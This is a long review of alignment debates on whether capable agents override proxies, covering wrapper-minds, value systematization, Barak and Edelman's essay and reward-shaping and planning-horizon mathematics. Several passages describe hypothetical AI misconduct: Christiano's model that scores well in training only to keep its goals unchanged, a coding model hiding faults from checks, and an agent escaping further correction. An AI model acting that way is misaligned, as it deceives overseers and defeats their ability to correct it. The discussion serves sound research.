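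Thane Ruthenis replied in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* that training pushes agents towards the wrapper structure, although the process may stop halfway, as it did with humans. A bundle of quick rules can serve R, whatever the training rewards, in a narrow environment, but in a sufficiently varied set of environments every proxy will diverge from R somewhere, so only an agent that pursues R itself will do well in all of them. Some of those environments will also have so few resources that any effort spent on another goal causes failure, so training will gradually remove other goals. If Ruthenis is right, proxies learned early in training tend not to survive it.

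The CoinRun result fits part of this argument, since a few levels with the coin in a new place greatly weakened the proxy. But the researchers already knew which feature to vary. A commenter critical of Ruthenis similarly argued that designers can't anticipate every situation a capable AI will meet. The commenter also pointed out that an agent with some other goal X could score as highly as one that wanted R if it understood its training well enough. If "varied enough" just means "varied enough to produce an agent that wants R", the argument becomes circular.

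Ruthenis then argued that no agent can store a rule for every situation, so a capable one must be able to produce new rules, and training will favour producing rules that serve R. The critic agreed that capable agents adapt in this way, but thought an agent could use this ability to serve the values it already had. By the time the ability was that general, the agent might also be able to avoid further correction. Humans can plan for almost anything, yet selection has not made them plan for genetic fitness. Ruthenis answered that an AI wouldn't escape its training the moment it became capable, so training would still have time to move its goals closer to R.

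Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that an agent that runs on competing rules can still be far-sighted. A network rewarded directly for its actions, without being given a planner, may still learn to plan internally. Even rules that involve no planning may respond to what is useful, because training selected them for their usefulness. Such an agent could therefore gather resources for its separate goals without first merging them into one.

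### Whether reflection gives an agent a reason to drop an end

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes another way scattered values might become one goal, in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians, for example, begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. The process trades simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means keeping one's existing values. An AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to want power over the world, while one that valued obedience and human morality might come to want whatever its users would have wanted in ideal conditions.

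Someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever a lie is useful. That person has fully stopped valuing honesty for its own sake and now treats it as an interim proxy for welfare rather than a terminal goal. Ngo thinks shard theorists overlook how much of an agent's earlier motivation could disappear like this.

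In the comments, a critic who appears to be Ruthenis argued that if an agent values X, Y and Z for their own sake, discovering a simpler W that generates all three gives it no reason to care about W instead. The agent might use W to plan faster, but it would keep checking its plans against X, Y and Z. For example, an agent that loves only Alice and Bob but plans on the scale of whole countries may work to improve the economy for everyone because that helps Alice and Bob, but the economy remains a means. The critic suspected that people drift from the particular value to the general one because they lose track of which was the end.

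Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to keep as they are. Someone who follows moral rules may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people towards one, wrong to push someone into its path, and irrelevant whether one acts by lever or by hand. These judgements conflict, so the person has to give up at least one. Ngo compared this to biology before Darwin, when people saw that organisms suited their surroundings but had only a confused idea of fitness, which a better theory later changed.

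This is a good reason to revise a vague value, but a weaker reason to give up a clear one. The critic imagined someone who loves a friend and understands the friend's character accurately. That love would not change if the person learned how the friend's cells work. It might change if they learned that the friend's job harms other people, but only because they also care about those people. Ngo's argument requires the agent to want simple values, or preferences that give an answer in a wide range of situations. Either is a further goal that has to outweigh the value it would replace. Ngo accepts that the idea is very speculative and expects early advanced AI to be more conservative than humans, because larger networks have less need to simplify.

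An agent might also delete a value that its other values always outweigh. The critic's example is a psychopath who wants money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. If the thrill is worth 3 units and the murder would always lose him at least 10 units of money and power, the wish never affects a choice, and dropping it saves some thought. But an agent that looks far enough ahead may foresee a day when the loss falls to 2. The longer its horizon, the more such days it has to rule out before it can safely delete the value by its own standards.

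People who say they have simplified their values may not have done so. Another commenter on *Value systematization* argued that a person who writes down a neat moral system has described their values without replacing them. When the system conflicts with one of those values, the person may follow the system and feel bad about it, which is closer to overriding the value than to ceasing to hold it.

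Training can remove a value without giving the agent any reason to drop it. In Ngo's example, an AI has learned to value resources in general and is then trained further in a setting where money is the only resource. There, valuing money gets as much reward as valuing resources in general. If valuing money is also simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear.

Much of the disagreement about foresight therefore depends on whether the agent treats the proxy as a means or as an end. Marklund and colleagues show how much this matters with a small three-state model. The agent spends a long time in a common state worth nothing, passes through an intermediate state worth −1, reaches a final state worth a large amount, and then returns to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the intermediate state. Suppose the final state is worth 20 and the agent spends an average of 100 steps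 in the common state each round. Repeating the journey gains 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step, while staying in the intermediate state loses 1 a step.

Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of -1. Once in this state, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values staying there for ever at 10 and moving on at about 20, so it continues to the final state. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 100 and moving on only about 70, because the agent gives more weight to the long wait afterwards. The more far-sighted agent therefore stays at the proxy for ever. If it had valued the intermediate state only as a means to the final one, it would have moved on at either discount factor.

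## The case that planning far ahead pays too little to displace short-term measures

The third position on proxies starts from how little planners know about the distant future. The agent in Marklund and colleagues' model knows where each state leads and how long it will have to wait there on average. Managers planning a firm's next twenty years lack that knowledge because they can't foresee how competitors, laws and customers will change. An elaborate twenty-year forecast may therefore serve them no better than watching sales.

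Barak and Edelman, both computer scientists, argued against the idea that an AI could take over the world by out-planning everyone else. They considered their claims more likely true than false, but said they hadn't proved them. Their essay gives a reason why an agent might keep relying on proxies however capable it becomes, though it isn't specifically about proxies.

The essay calls a goal long-term only if it needs planning comparable to a world takeover in time, complexity and the number of other agents involved. Maximising a company's value over a decade qualifies. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification are all short-term goals, because people can judge the result on its merits once it exists. Réti therefore gave up his queen for a short-term goal, and the essay is compatible with chess programs that override a material count. One reader objected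 that science has long-term programmes too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman's proof showed that the outline worked.

### Where forecasts stop improving

Barak and Edelman's main example is the weather. Forecasters with powerful computers easily beat simple methods over a few days, but their advantage shrinks for later dates, until the best forecast is roughly the average for the time of year. This happens because small differences in the atmosphere's present state grow into large ones. Suppose an error in the initial measurements doubles every two days. A weather service that halves the initial error gains two days of useful forecasts, and one that cuts it by a factor of a thousand gains only about twenty.

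They expect economies and other large human systems to behave similarly, because their many agents are hard to predict. Far enough ahead, a rule of thumb predicts as well as the most sophisticated model. Extra foresight would then help an agent override a proxy only within the range where forecasts are good.

This doesn't make the proxy reliable, because if nothing predicts whether a firm will exist in twenty years, this quarter's sales don't either. Sales are worth following only if they correlate with survival about as well as any forecast does and are easier to obtain.

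One critic replied that chaos erases information about the starting point only in systems that stay within a fixed range of states, as the weather roughly does. Wealth and technology have grown for centuries without settling into such a range, so an agent could plan for the far future by building up both. Barak answered that these trends are predictable, but a simple model captures them best and the rest is noise over the long run. The critic thought this needed a more rigorous argument, because slow and fast processes affect one another and a planner can start from the slow ones.

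The essay also compares two ways for a firm to use AI. An AI adviser recommends individual decisions, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and explains how each would improve something people can measure. An AI chief executive chooses a whole strategy, whose steps needn't improve any measure along the way. Nobody can briefly explain why the strategy should work, and the firm may benefit only by following it to the end. Barak and Edelman compare this to a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify. They see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and doubt that a sensible board would trust one blindly.

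The adviser does override one proxy, this year's profit, but only in favour of another, market share. According to Barak and Edelman, great chief executives' gut feelings are often about which metrics matter most. Such measures also let people check the AI's work, since a board that can't understand a plan can still track market share. That would be a reason to keep a proxy even if the AI could foresee the result perfectly.

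Barak and Edelman cite army entrance tests taken by Swedish men as evidence that long-range decisions depend less on raw cognitive ability. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it, although they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if running a company depended mainly on processing information quickly, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

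Christiano considered this the weakest part of the essay. Firms choose executives imperfectly and for several qualities at once, which lowers the average for any one quality. The executives' scores also rise with firm size, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in the largest, as one would expect if ability helped.

### When a shorter plan gives a better result

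An agent can do worse by planning further ahead, even if it has unlimited time to calculate. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, use separate discount factors for an agent's objective and its planning. If the agent's model is correct, it does best when the two are equal. If it estimated the model from limited experience, a smaller planning discount factor may give better results.

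Suppose the objective has a discount factor of 0.99 and the agent must choose between two doors. The left door pays 10 at once and ends the game. The right door pays nothing at once, but has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a room that pays 1 at every step for ever. Discounted to the moment of choice, the room is worth 99, so the right door is worth about 5 and the agent should go left.

But the agent doesn't know the 5 per cent figure and has seen only two earlier attempts at the right door. There is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them reached the room. If so, the agent estimates the chance of reaching it at a half or more, values the door at 49.5 or more, and goes right. An agent that plans with a discount factor of 0.5 values the room at only 1, so it never makes this mistake. After a hundred earlier attempts, the far-sighted agent's chance of going wrong falls to about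 1 per cent. The short-sighted agent can also choose wrongly. If the true chance of reaching the room were 30 per cent, the right door would be worth about 30, but the short-sighted agent would still go left however much data it had.

Jiang and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting, which happens when a learner has so many candidates that one fits the data by luck. Here the candidates are policies, and they count how many could be best when the rewards are fixed but the rest of the world can work in any way. When the planning discount factor γ is 0, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in every state can be best (assuming no ties). The count never falls as γ rises. If some states offer better rewards than others, it eventually reaches at least A^(S−2), where A is the number of actions and S the number of states. With two actions and ten states, at least 256 of the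 1,024 possible policies could then be best.

They also prove a limit on how much an agent can lose by planning with an estimated model. Let γ_e be the objective's discount factor, γ the planner's, R the largest possible reward, n the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state, and N the number of policies that could be best at γ. When the agent knows the rewards and none is negative, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is no greater than:

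(γ_e − γ)R / [(1 − γ_e)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAN / δ) / 2n]

The first term is the loss from short-sightedness, which disappears when γ equals γ_e. The second is the loss from a faulty model. It contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 4 when γ is 0.5 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. Halving this term takes four times as much data.

The formula explains why an intermediate horizon can be best, but it is too loose to identify which horizon that is. With γ_e at 0.99, an agent can earn at most 100R in total, and with γ at 0.5, the first term alone allows a loss of 98R.

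Jiang and colleagues measured the effect in 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions, setting the objective's discount factor to 0.99. The planner learned about each world from 5 to 50 records of random behaviour, each ten steps long. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data, from an average of roughly 0.4 to 0.65. By a common conversion, in which a discount factor γ gives a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, the objective reached about 100 steps ahead and the best plans only two or three.

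These worlds suit short plans, however. Each action leads at random to one of five states, so the effects of a choice mostly fade within a few steps and planning further ahead helps little. Short-sightedness would do much more harm in a world with a distant prize that can be reached only through careful preparation.

The researchers found a similar pattern when the planner had an accurate model but could only sample possible futures from it. In RockSample, a test problem in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks, episodes usually last hundreds of steps. Searching to an intermediate depth, far short of a whole episode, always earned the most reward. The best depth increased as the number of sampled futures rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

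Barak and Edelman's argument differs from this one because it concerns events that nobody could predict with any realistic amount of data. In the random worlds, the agent doesn't know the probabilities but could learn them, and with unlimited data the best planning horizon would match the objective's. Long plans do harm when the agent has the odds wrong. Chance alone reduces what a longer plan can gain but doesn't make it worse than a short one, because an agent that knows the odds can allow for them.

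An agent that shortens its plans because its model is inaccurate still has the same distant goal. It follows near-term rewards as a means to that goal, and should plan further ahead when its model improves. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method that learns how much a model's errors accumulate around each state and sets the planning horizon there accordingly. An agent built this way could override a proxy where it can predict the consequences accurately and rely on the proxy elsewhere.

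### What short-term training produces

Barak and Edelman also argue that long tasks give an AI too little to learn from, because the useful signal shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. If a reward comes only after the last step, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching the reward is 60 per cent for a ten-step task, 0.6 per cent for a hundred steps and about 1 in 28,500 for two hundred.

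AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, avoided the worst of this because the rules allow few moves and a program can return to an earlier position and try something else. A company can't go back to last year and make different decisions. Designers could instead add shaping rewards, like the points in the boat race.

Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to keep training some powerful systems on short-term objectives, such as predicting the next word. They doubted that experience on the job would change such a system much. They estimated that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens, or pieces of text, in a year. At that rate, a training run of a trillion tokens equals about 500,000 years of experience, although the essay mistakenly gives 5 million.

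They expect short-term training to produce short-term aims, and illustrate this with a model that writes "blah" over and over. In training, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored well by giving a high probability to the next word in a text. The first few blahs would score badly because they are unexpected, but after ten or so, another blah is very likely and would score well. A model that optimised its total score over a long passage might accept low scores on the first few blahs to get high scores on the rest.

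As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model loses 3 points for each word of ordinary text, 10 for each of the first ten blahs and 0.1 for each later one. Repeating "blah" then loses fewer points than ordinary text only in passages longer than 34 words.

GPT-3 doesn't sacrifice accuracy on one word to do better on later ones, because training never rewards it for doing so. During training it predicts one word of a human text and then reads the word the person wrote, so its predictions have no effect on the words that follow. Barak and Edelman make the same argument about a coding model that writes the tests for its own later work. They conclude that short-term training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal is correlated with the training objective.

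Christiano replied that almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to score well in training. If the model wants some distant result and understands that training will change its goals if it scores badly, it has a reason to score well whatever that result is. Few short-term goals give it such a reason, apart from the goal of scoring well itself. Models with any of these goals would behave alike in training. Christiano put the chance at about 25 per cent that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes. He added that the model wouldn't need to be better than humans at long-range planning.

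Such a model would follow the short-term measure closely without valuing it. If it became confident that training could no longer change it, it would have no further reason to follow the measure.

Edelman thought Christiano's mechanism plausible but speculative. Edelman expected a suitable short-term goal to produce better scores than a distant one, because a model with a short-term goal can learn what works over many tasks, while a model with a distant goal has to reason its way to a good score within each task. The mechanism would also have to operate nearly every time to refute the essay, which denies only that long-term goals are necessary for powerful AI. Christiano agreed that the situation would be much better if the mechanism operated only sometimes, but warned that people might not be able to tell which models it had affected.

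Developers might also lengthen a model's horizon by accident. Christiano imagined them judging a coding model by how its software performs in the first hour after release. The model could score well by hiding faults for an hour. If the developers later discovered the faults and trained the model against hiding them, it might stop, or it might learn to hide them from later checks as well. Christiano guessed there was a 40 per cent chance of a significant problem of this sort. Edelman doubted that businesses would ignore the early signs, because some of the faults would cost them money.

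### The predictions in 2026

By December 2026 AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This fits the essay's main claim, since Barak and Edelman expected AI to excel at engineering and counted software written to a specification as a short-term goal. But these results weaken the argument about fading signals. A day's work can involve hundreds of steps, and an agent with a 5 per cent chance of hitting a dead end at each step would almost never finish. With a 0.1 per cent chance, it would complete a thousand steps 37 per cent of the time and have plenty of successes to learn from. A model that already knows how to code hits far fewer dead ends from the start than one acting at random. Developers can also restore a program to an earlier state, much as AlphaZero could return to an earlier position, so success with software may not carry over to running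 a company, where mistakes are harder to undo.

Forecasting contests bear more directly on whether skill stops helping at longer range. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance (p = 0.935). Their lead in the second quarter of 2025 had been about 20 points. People still took the top four individual places. On a different set of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds AI about level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

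A tie doesn't show whether greater skill would help, because both sides could be close to the limit of what anyone can know. Older evidence suggests that skill still matters when forecasting nearly a year ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did at 60 days. Any limit on predictability for questions like these therefore lies more than a few months ahead.

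A Google DeepMind model now forecasts hurricanes three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Barak and Edelman had allowed for this kind of progress, and a gain of one day does not undermine their argument about diminishing returns. Weather forecasts still become random at about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times. The DeepMind model can also produce 1,000 scenarios for each storm, so emergency planners can prepare for several possible tracks. Unpredictability harms such plans less than it harms a strategy that needs every step to go as expected.

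Planners also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they take a particular action. Before giving up a quarter's sales, a manager wants to know how the firm would do with and without the sacrifice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead planners about what an action causes. A bad economy may help a party win an election, for example, so the party's victory may be followed by poor economic results that it didn't cause. The institute is studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

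AI forecasts over several years remain largely untested. The Metaculus Cup, which an AI won for the first time in September 2026, covers only four months. A forecaster at Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasters, thinks human judgement still has an edge over longer periods, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. Even events a few months away can surprise forecasters. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did in September. Barak and Edelman proposed a thought experiment in which a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competes against a firm run entirely by AI, but a real contest would take years to produce a result.

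## When an interim reward changes the best plan, and when it does not

Calculation can settle part of the disagreement between the three positions. Whether a perfect planner gives up an interim reward depends on whether the reward is a goal in itself, a training bonus or only an estimate of what comes later.

### Waiting for a larger reward

Suppose an agent can take a reward r now or wait n steps for a larger reward R, and taking r rules out R. An agent that maximises discounted reward waits only if:

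γ^n × R > r

Suppose an agent can either take a reward r = 1 now or wait n = 20 steps for a reward R = 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.90, the later reward is worth 1.22 now, so the agent waits. With γ at 0.85, it is worth only 0.39, so the agent takes the immediate reward. The choice switches at γ = (r/R)^(1/n), which is about 0.891 here.

The condition also gives the longest wait an agent will accept for ten times the reward, which is 14 steps at a discount factor of 0.85, 21 at 0.90 and 229 at 0.99. An agent with a discount factor of 0.85 therefore takes the reward of 1 when the 10 is twenty steps away, but refuses it when the 10 is fourteen steps away. Its values and foresight are the same in both cases, so a single choice is weak evidence of how much it cares about the larger reward.

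Risk shortens the wait an agent will accept. If the larger reward has a 2 per cent chance of disappearing at each step, an agent with a discount factor of 0.90 multiplies that reward's value by 0.882 per step instead of 0.90. The reward of 10 is therefore worth 0.81, and the agent takes the reward of 1. This is a mild version of Barak and Edelman's point about unpredictable worlds, and it applies even to an agent that knows the odds exactly.

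The best plan also depends on whether the interim reward comes once or repeatedly. If the agent could collect 1 at each of the twenty steps, it would never wait for the 10, because the small rewards add up to 20 even without discounting. If R were 30, it would wait only with a discount factor above about 0.964. Similarly, a firm might accept one poor quarter for the sake of its long-term survival but reasonably refuse to accept twenty.

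In all these cases, an agent that waits overrides the smaller reward but still values it.

### A bonus that cancels out

Designers often add shaping rewards to training, like the points in the boat race. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which of these bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), known as its potential. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus a bonus:

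F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three moves, from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the last state ends the task and has a potential of 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between.

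Réti's queen sacrifice can serve as a test. Let the potential be White's material balance, set to 0 once the game ends, and let γ be 0.9.

| White's move | Balance before | Balance after Black's reply | Bonus | Bonus discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen offer | −3 | −12 | −7.8 | −7.80 |
| Bishop check | −12 | −12 | +1.2 | +1.08 |
| Mate | −12 | 0 (game over) | +12.0 | +9.72 |

The last column adds up to 3. If White had kept the queen and drawn after sixty moves, the discounted bonuses would also have come to 3. A program trained with this bonus gets an immediate penalty for giving up the queen, but the sacrifice is still its best move.

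In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation and shows that the result is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus. The bonus therefore lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. It also lowers the value of every policy in s by Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

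*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the condition that any potential left at the end of the task must not depend on the agent's actions. Setting it to 0 in every final state satisfies this condition. Suppose the designers of the chess program instead left the material count in place after mate. The bonuses for Réti's combination would then total −5.7, while those for a three-move draw with the balance still at −3 would total 0.8. If a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0, the program would choose the draw.

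In the second row of the table, White gets a positive bonus for a move that leaves the material unchanged, a subtlety that *A Unified Framework* also points out. With discounting, an agent can collect positive bonuses while going round in a circle, but it can't gain overall by doing so. If White could stay at −12 for ever, the bonuses of 1.2 a move would add up to 12 after discounting, exactly what White gets at once for ending the game.

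### A bonus that doesn't cancel

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost none on the way back. If they had subtracted as much reward for each metre lost as they gave for each metre gained, a full circle would have earned a total of zero, assuming no discounting.

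Klassen's slides reduce the problem to a line of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move along the line has a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal has a reward of 100. A bonus of 3 for every forward move along the line raises the reward for those moves to 2. The agent then gains 1 each time it steps back and then forward again.

Whether the agent ever reaches the goal then depends on how far ahead it looks. At the fourth position it can enter the goal for 100 or shuttle back and forth for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, shuttling is worth about 49, so the agent enters the goal. With 0.999, shuttling is worth about 499, so it never does. The better choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.995. The more patient agent is the one that fails its designers, as with Marklund and colleagues' agent, which stayed for ever in a state its designers had mistakenly rewarded.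 The patient agent keeps shuttling because the bonus is part of what it is maximising, not because it lacks foresight.

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions and no discounting, a step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained. A round trip then gives a total reward of −2, the same as without any bonus, so the agent has no reason to make one.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore can't be sure that such a change is safe. It can still be harmless in a particular environment. On Klassen's line, for example, a bonus of 1 for each forward move would be harmless, since a round trip would still lose 1.

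### Why a potential works like a first guess

A bonus that does not change the best policy can still make learning much faster. In the best case, the potential equals the true value function. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) shows that an agent then needs to look only one step ahead, because the bonus already accounts for all the later consequences of each move.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learners. One receives the bonus, while the other starts with the state's potential added to its estimate of each action's value. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. The potential is therefore equivalent to an initial estimate of which states are promising. If the second learner gets enough experience for its estimates to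 become correct, they no longer depend on the potential. The learner has then stopped using the proxy, and it has done so through learning, without any look-ahead.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports mixed results from attempts to extend the theorem. Letting the potential change over time leaves the best policy unchanged. In 2015, researchers proposed a way to convert any bonus into a potential that also depends on the agent's actions, but in 2022 others showed that this conversion can change the best policy. Their alternative shrinks the bonus to zero during training. This protects the final policy without requiring the agent to learn to ignore the proxy, since the designers remove it.

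The theorem is about the best policy over the whole task, and an agent with limited look-ahead may not find that policy. Sun and colleagues point out that if the agent adds up its rewards over only k steps, the potential of the state where it stops doesn't cancel. In Réti's position, White sees a total bonus of −7.8 after one move and −6.7 after two. The total rises to 3 only on the third move, which also wins the game.

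### An estimate that guides a search

A planner can also use a proxy to choose where to search first. Route-finding programs often use a method called A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. For each place it has reached, the program adds the distance travelled so far to an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight-line distance to the destination. It repeatedly takes the place with the lowest total and follows the roads leading out of it. It stops when the destination has the lowest total.

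Suppose a driver wants to get from S to G. From S, roads lead to A (4 km), B (3 km) and D (2 km). A is 6 km from G by road. B is 3 km from C, which is 3 km from G. D is a dead end.

| Place | Estimated distance left (km) | True distance left (km) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 11 |

From S, the program gives A a total of 8, B a total of 9 and D a total of 12. It follows the roads from A first and finds a 10 km route to G. Because B's total is lower than 10, it continues through B to C, which also has a total of 9, and finds a 9 km route from S to G. No other place has a lower total, so it returns this route.

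The estimate made A look better than it was, and the search corrected the mistake. The estimate also saved work, since the program never explored D. With every estimate set to 0, the program would have explored S, D, B, A and C in that order and found the same route.

The program always finds the shortest route if no estimate exceeds the true distance. Until it finds that route, some place on it is always waiting with a total no greater than the route's full length. A longer route to G has a higher total, so the program can't choose it first. If the estimate for B were 8 instead of 6, B would have a total of 11, and the program would stop at the 10 km route through A instead of the shortest one.

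To save time, a program can give the estimate more weight. Weighted A*, which Ira Pohl studied in 1970, uses the total g + w × h, where w is greater than 1. If w is 2, A has a total of 12 and B a total of 15, so the program explores A, finds G with a total of 10, and stops. It has explored two places instead of four, but its route is 10 km instead of 9.

If the estimates never exceed the true distances, the route the program finds can't be more than w times as long as the shortest one. A place on the shortest route now has a total of at most w times that route's length, so the program can't stop at a route longer than that. With a weight of 2, the limit here is 18 km, and the program's route is much shorter. With any weight below 7/6, the program would still have found the 9 km route.

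### An estimate where the search stops

A* searches until it reaches the destination. A planner that has to stop sooner relies on its value function to estimate the reward beyond that point. The discounted reward it loses, compared with a perfect planner, depends on how wrong that function is and how many steps ahead the planner applies it.

Let ε be the largest error that the agent's value function makes in any state. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved in 1994 that an agent looking one step ahead loses at most:

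2γε / (1 − γ)

The factor of 2 appears because the estimate may be too high by ε for a bad state and too low by ε for a good one. The γ in the numerator discounts the next state by one step. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for the agent repeating the mistake at every step forever.

The result requires a finite number of states and actions and a discount factor below 1. It also assumes that the agent knows the immediate rewards and the probability of each outcome, so its only error is in its estimates of later value.

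A firm with an unwanted warehouse can come very close to this limit. The rent is 1.79 a month, and the firm can close the warehouse at any time for free. Having the warehouse and having closed it are both worth 0, since the firm can avoid all further rent by closing it. But the firm overestimates the value of having the warehouse by 1 and underestimates the value of having closed it by 1. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, keeping it for another month appears to be worth −1.79 + 0.9, or −0.89, while closing it appears to be worth −0.90. The firm therefore keeps the warehouse, and makes the same choice every month. Its total discounted loss is 17.9, just under the limit of 18.

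Looking two months ahead solves the problem, even though the firm's estimates are as wrong as before. The best plan that starts with paying rent appears to be worth about −2.59, compared with −0.81 for closing at once, so the firm closes the warehouse.

### How much each further step helps

When an agent looks H steps ahead, the error in its estimate counts for less because the estimate applies to a more distant state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves that each step of exact calculation shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. Looking H steps ahead is equivalent to improving the estimate H − 1 times and then looking one step ahead. Putting the improved estimate into Singh and Yee's formula gives a limit of:

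2γ^H × ε / (1 − γ)

The published versions of this result differ. The survey gives the limit as γ^H × ε, without the factor 2/(1 − γ). That can't be right, because it would limit the loss to 0.9 for the firm looking one month ahead, and that firm loses 17.9.

*Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018) gives another version, with a smaller limit for robots that make a new plan at every step:

2γ^H × ε / (1 − γ^H)

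However, its proof assumes that the agent completes each H-step plan before making the next. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) uses the same argument and explicitly assumes no replanning.

The difference matters for an agent that keeps revising its plan. Suppose the rent is now 1.6 a month, and the firm can also move its stock to a free storage unit for one month and then close. It overrates the unit by 1, underrates having closed by 1, and correctly values the warehouse at 0. Looking two months ahead, the firm values paying rent now and moving next month at −1.6 + 0.81, or −0.79. It values leaving now by either route at −0.81, because it will then have closed within the two months. So it pays the rent and plans to move next month, but the next month it makes the same calculation and pays again.

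If the firm had stuck to its first plan, it would have lost 1.6. By replanning every month, it loses 16. This is far above the smaller formula's limit of 8.5 but just within the larger formula's limit of 16.2. Like Professor Procrastinate, the firm chooses a first step that makes sense only if a second step follows. If it looked three months ahead, it would leave at once.

The table gives both limits for an error of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9.

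| Steps of look-ahead | Limit if the agent completes each plan | Limit if it replans at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

These are worst cases. Replanning often helps in practice, because the agent can respond to events it didn't plan for. A smaller limit doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, and deeper search sometimes makes play worse.

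The same reasoning gives a condition for a single decision. Let Δ be the amount by which an action is truly worse than the best one. An agent that looks H steps ahead can't choose that action if:

Δ > 2γ^H × ε

In the first warehouse example, paying another month's rent is worse than closing by 1.79. The right-hand side is 1.8 for one month of look-ahead and 1.62 for two, so two months are enough. In the second example the difference is 1.6, so the firm needs three months, which lower the right-hand side to 1.46. The larger the loss from following a misleading proxy, therefore, the less look-ahead an agent needs to be certain of overriding it. Smaller mistakes can persist with much more look-ahead, and the agent would need 51 steps to rule out every action that is worse by 0.01.

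*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, in finite problems with discounting, a long enough look-ahead produces an optimal policy however bad the estimate of the rewards beyond it is. This is because a finite problem has a limited number of actions, so there is a smallest possible mistake, and a long enough look-ahead rules out even that one.

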